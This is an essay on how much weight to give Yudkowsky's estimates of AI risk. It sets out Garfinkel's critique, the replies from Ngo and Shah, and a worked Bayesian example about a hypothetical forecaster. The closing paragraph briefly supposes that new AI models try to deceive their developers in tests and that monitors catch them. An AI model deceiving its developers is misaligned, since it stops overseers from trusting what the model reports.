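By 2022, Yudkowsky was writing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought many people were frightened largely because Yudkowsky in particular believed this. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk this century was a few per cent.

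Garfinkel's clearest examples from Yudkowsky's record are old. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected extremely powerful nanotechnology "no later than 2010", and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel's later examples are about overconfidence. He thinks Yudkowsky had weak reasons in 2008 for expecting a few programmers with little computing power to transform the world abruptly. He also thinks Yudkowsky's early arguments about AI risk had too many gaps to justify the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky recalls having assigned.

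Garfinkel called his list of examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists and come to think that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. He picked the examples that came to mind, then realized he couldn't show they were typical.

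One critic replied that a similar list could make any leading effective altruist look even worse. The critic compared the nanotechnology forecast to a school essay, since Yudkowsky was barely 20 when he made it, and pointed out that he had called his date for AI "only a guess" that depended on funding. Yudkowsky has also disowned his early work, and on his website he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name.

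Garfinkel rejected the comparison with a school essay because few 20-year-olds decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then devote their careers to preventing it, and because Yudkowsky's old forecast closely resembles his current one. He has a point, but although disowning a failed prediction doesn't remove it from someone's record, it is some evidence that they won't repeat the mistake. That evidence would be stronger if Yudkowsky had explained what he learned from being wrong about nanotechnology, but Garfinkel knew of no place where he had.

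The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made a more fundamental objection, writing that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for original thinkers. He argued that most people have no embarrassing predictions about AI from 2001 because they had no ideas about it. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should correct for this and then give Yudkowsky's worldview considerable weight. He also recommended reading Christiano's list of specific agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky instead of Garfinkel's post, so that people could judge the arguments themselves.

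Garfinkel agreed that Christiano's list was more useful than his own post, but replied that most people can't fully judge the arguments and so will rely partly on other people's conclusions. He also said Ngo was treating two questions as one, namely whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker and whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. The first person to take a neglected theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. They may be attached to the idea, and they may have been early because they became confident before the evidence justified it.

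Ngo replied that exact probabilities rarely matter. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed and gave the example of preventing pandemics that could end humanity. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, such work makes a difference in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it makes a difference in half of them, so it is worth 5,000 times as much. Ngo suggested dividing resources among several coherent views of the world instead of averaging their numbers, with each view's share going to the projects that are most important under that view. Shah thought this was reasonable but pointed out that people would still have to decide the size of each share. Cutting one view's share from 50% to 30% would move a fifth of the money.

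Ngo's approach works well for a foundation looking for neglected ideas, and one that had funded Yudkowsky's ideas early would have benefited from using it. Garfinkel's distinction is more useful to someone who only wants to know how likely AI is to kill them. A person who is 99% sure of something can persuade others with an argument they can check, or with a record of being right when that sure. Yudkowsky has no such record, so readers who can't evaluate his argument have little reason to adopt his estimate. The same goes for anyone who is 99% sure that AI is safe.

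### A worked judgment

Suppose Hugo published dozens of dated predictions about AI in 2021. Five years later, a fair grader counts related predictions only once and finds that the record favours Hugo over other informed forecasters by 10 to 1. This is a very good record. Hugo now disagrees with those forecasters about whether AI will pass a particular test next year, whether takeoff will be fast, and whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

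Before looking at Hugo's record, a reader gives him a one-in-four chance of being the better guide on each question. The reader then estimates the chance that Hugo's skill carries over to that question. If it does, the record counts 10:1 in his favor. If it doesn't, the record counts 1:1, leaving the odds unchanged. With an 80% chance of carrying over, the ratio is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. This raises the odds on Hugo from 1:3 to about 2.7:1, or a 73% chance that he is the better guide. The last two columns average Hugo's forecast with the others', weighting his by the reader's trust in him.

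| Question | Hugo's forecast | Other forecasts | Chance that skill carries over | Likelihood ratio | Reader before | Reader after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the test next year | 60% | 30% | 80% | 8.2 | 37.5% | 52% |
| Takeoff is fast | 70% | 30% | 10% | 1.9 | 40% | 45.5% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 40% | 2% | 2% | 1.2 | 11.5% | 12.7% |

The 80% chance for next year's test is high because Hugo earned his record on similar questions. It should be below 100% because conditions change and he may have had an advantage that others now share. It should also be lower for questions further ahead, as Kokotajlo's accuracy fell between the first and third years covered by his 2021 essay.

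Takeoff depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research, and someone can predict test scores or revenue well without knowing that. In Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of AI 2027, for example, revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario while the effect of AI on research was well behind. Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about takeoff, though they expect much the same in the years before it. The table therefore gives only a 10% chance that Hugo's skill carries over.

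A catastrophe also depends on other things, such as whether AI systems will have harmful goals and whether people can stop them. Hugo's record doesn't cover any of this, and there was no sign in the 2022 tournament that accurate forecasters agree about it. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably say 0% instead of 2%, which would leave the reader at 11.5%. Someone who thinks 2% is far too low could use 10% and would end up at about 17%.

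Hugo's record can still affect the reader's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by changing when they expect powerful AI. Suppose the reader thinks powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does arrive. If they raise the first figure to 70% because of Hugo's record, the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 rises from 5% to 7%. They can make this change without believing anything Hugo says about how dangerous AI is.

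Hugo could earn more trust on the two larger questions by making predictions more closely related to them. For takeoff, he could forecast how much AI will speed up research at leading companies, as measured by an experiment he names in advance. For catastrophe, he could forecast how often new models will try to deceive their developers in a specified set of tests, and how often monitoring systems will catch them. Someone who disagrees with him about the danger should forecast the same results.
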